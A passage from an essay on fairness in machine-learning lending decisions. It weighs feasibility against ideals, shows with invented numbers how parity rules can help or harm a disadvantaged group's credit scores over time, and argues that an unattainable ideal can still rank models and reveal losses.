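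Sahlgren could accept much of this. In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, Sahlgren says that anyone who treats fairness as a long-term target must find steps that are permissible as well as effective, which means weighing their drawbacks against their benefits. The two sides differ most clearly in how they use feasibility. In the 2024 article, Sahlgren starts with two criteria and asks whether people could satisfy both. Erman and colleagues think feasibility may be even more important earlier, when researchers choose which principles to adopt.

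They propose two constraints on that choice. First, a principle must suit its function, including the practice it governs and when it will apply. Merit should count heavily in appointing a professor, for instance, but perhaps less in choosing who will run a family business. Second, a principle must fit the theorist's other commitments. If two commitments conflict, the theorist must drop one or show that there is no real conflict.

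The second constraint supports Sahlgren's argument. Equalized odds and sufficiency conflict only when predictions are imperfect and base rates differ. A lender can therefore hold both as ideals and regard the present conflict as a result of circumstances. Holding both would be incoherent if they conflicted in every possible situation.

Erman and colleagues also warn that theorists who propose only what seems feasible may become too conservative, since people once thought it impossible to abolish slavery or let women vote. This warning hardly applies to Sahlgren, who stresses that soft constraints can change. A bigger problem for his optimism is their point that politics is a collective activity, full of conflicting interests and uncertainty. A government might know how to raise rural incomes and have the money, but still lose the vote on the policy.

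The philosophers G. A. Cohen and Andrew Mason argued that principles of justice are logically independent of what people can achieve. Erman and colleagues consider it reasonable, at least for algorithms, to say that people have a duty to meet a demand only if doing so is feasible. A lender can accept both views by separating what would be fairer from what it has a duty to do. It would be fairer if rural approvals were as reliable as city ones and error rates stayed equal, but an imperfect lender has no duty to achieve both this year.

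### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

If one part of an ideal is out of reach, satisfying as much of the rest as possible can be a mistake. This is the problem of the second best. Sahlgren explains that when a social condition that an ideal assumes doesn't hold, the best available distribution may not satisfy the ideal's principles. Suppose a just society would have equally good schools and would admit students to university on exam marks alone. If the schools are still unequal, switching to marks alone might only help students from the better ones.

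Lending has the same problem. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to a group after a lender or other decision-maker adopts a parity rule. They used a model with a single round of feedback, in which decisions change some measure of people's welfare, such as a credit score. Even in this simple model, common fairness criteria don't generally improve a group's welfare, and they can do harm where a lender with no fairness rule would not. Most earlier research had treated populations as static, and people commonly assumed that fairness criteria help the groups they are meant to protect.

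A small example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the score on average only if the borrower's chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A lender has 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group and approves the most reliable first:

| Applicants approved | Chance of repaying among the last 20 approved | Average change in the group's scores |
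|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 90% | +7 |
| 40 of 100 | 70% | +8 |
| 60 of 100 | 50% | +3 |
| 80 of 100 | 20% | −11 |

Without a parity requirement, the lender approves 40 of these applicants, and the group's average score rises by 8 points. If the lender approves 60% of the other group, statistical parity requires it to approve 60 applicants here too, and the average score rises by only 3 points. If it approves 80% of the other group, parity lowers the average score by 11 points. Applicants from this group then look riskier in the next round, and their base rate may be lower. A rule that equalizes approval rates can therefore widen the gap in repayment rates, which is the opposite of what Sahlgren hopes for.

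The same rule can also help. Suppose the lender's records understate how reliably this group repays, so the lender approves only 20 applicants. A parity rule that raised the number to 40 would increase the average gain from 7 points to 8. Liu and colleagues similarly found that a natural form of measurement error widens the range of conditions in which fairness criteria do well. A regulator therefore can't tell whether closing the gap in approval rates would help without knowing how the extra borrowers are likely to fare.

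Equal error rates can also have unequal effects over time. Somerstep and colleagues point out that members of an advantaged group may find it easier to get a mistake overturned. If a lender wrongly refuses a fifth of the good applicants in both the city and the countryside, but only the city applicants can afford to appeal, the rural applicants suffer more of the lasting harm.

Later researchers have tried to build these effects into the algorithm. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), Weber, Metevier and colleagues introduced ELF, which trains a classifier under a fairness requirement about long-term impact. ELF keeps the probability of returning an unfair classifier below a tolerance that the user sets. Given enough data and some mild assumptions, it will also find a fair classifier if one exists. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024)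 describes other methods that learn from past records, then estimate the delayed impact from later data and use the estimate to improve the next decisions. It adds that applicants change with the economy, so a lender has to keep checking its model.

These methods address the harm that Liu and colleagues identified, but they need data on what happened to people after earlier decisions, and someone must choose which outcomes to measure. A lender that chooses to protect credit scores, for example, might overlook borrowers who skip meals to repay on time.

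### What an unattainable ideal can still do

An ideal that nobody can meet can rank some of the options that people do have. Suppose the lender can choose between three models. Each approves 40 city applicants who would repay and 10 who would not, but they treat rural applicants differently:

| | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural applicants approved, would repay | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
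| Rural applicants approved, would not repay | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Gap in true positive rates, city and rural | 0 points | 0 points | 60 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Gap in share of approved applicants who repay | 30 points | 0 points | 30 points |

None of the models satisfies both equalized odds and sufficiency. The ideal still ranks F last, because each of the others is better than F in at least one respect and worse in none. It doesn't rank D against E, because each meets a criterion that the other fails. Most lenders would choose E because it is more accurate and would lead to 12 fewer bad loans, not because the ideal favors it.

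The ideal can also give a lender something to work toward. A lender that cares only about equally reliable approvals can adopt E and stop there, but one that wants to meet both criteria has a reason to ask why rural residents default more often, and perhaps to offer loans with payments timed to the harvest. It must still decide how to pursue the ideal, since raising rural approvals too quickly could leave many borrowers with debts they can't pay.

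Finally, people can use an unattainable ideal to identify a loss. If D is the best model the lender can build, half of its rural borrowers will default, compared with a fifth of its city borrowers. Nobody can blame the lender for not doing what the theorems rule out, but the difference is still a reason to give struggling rural borrowers more time to pay. A lender that had dropped sufficiency from its ideal because of the theorems might not notice that reason. The ideal doesn't determine how much extra time the lender should give, or whether taxpayers should share the cost.
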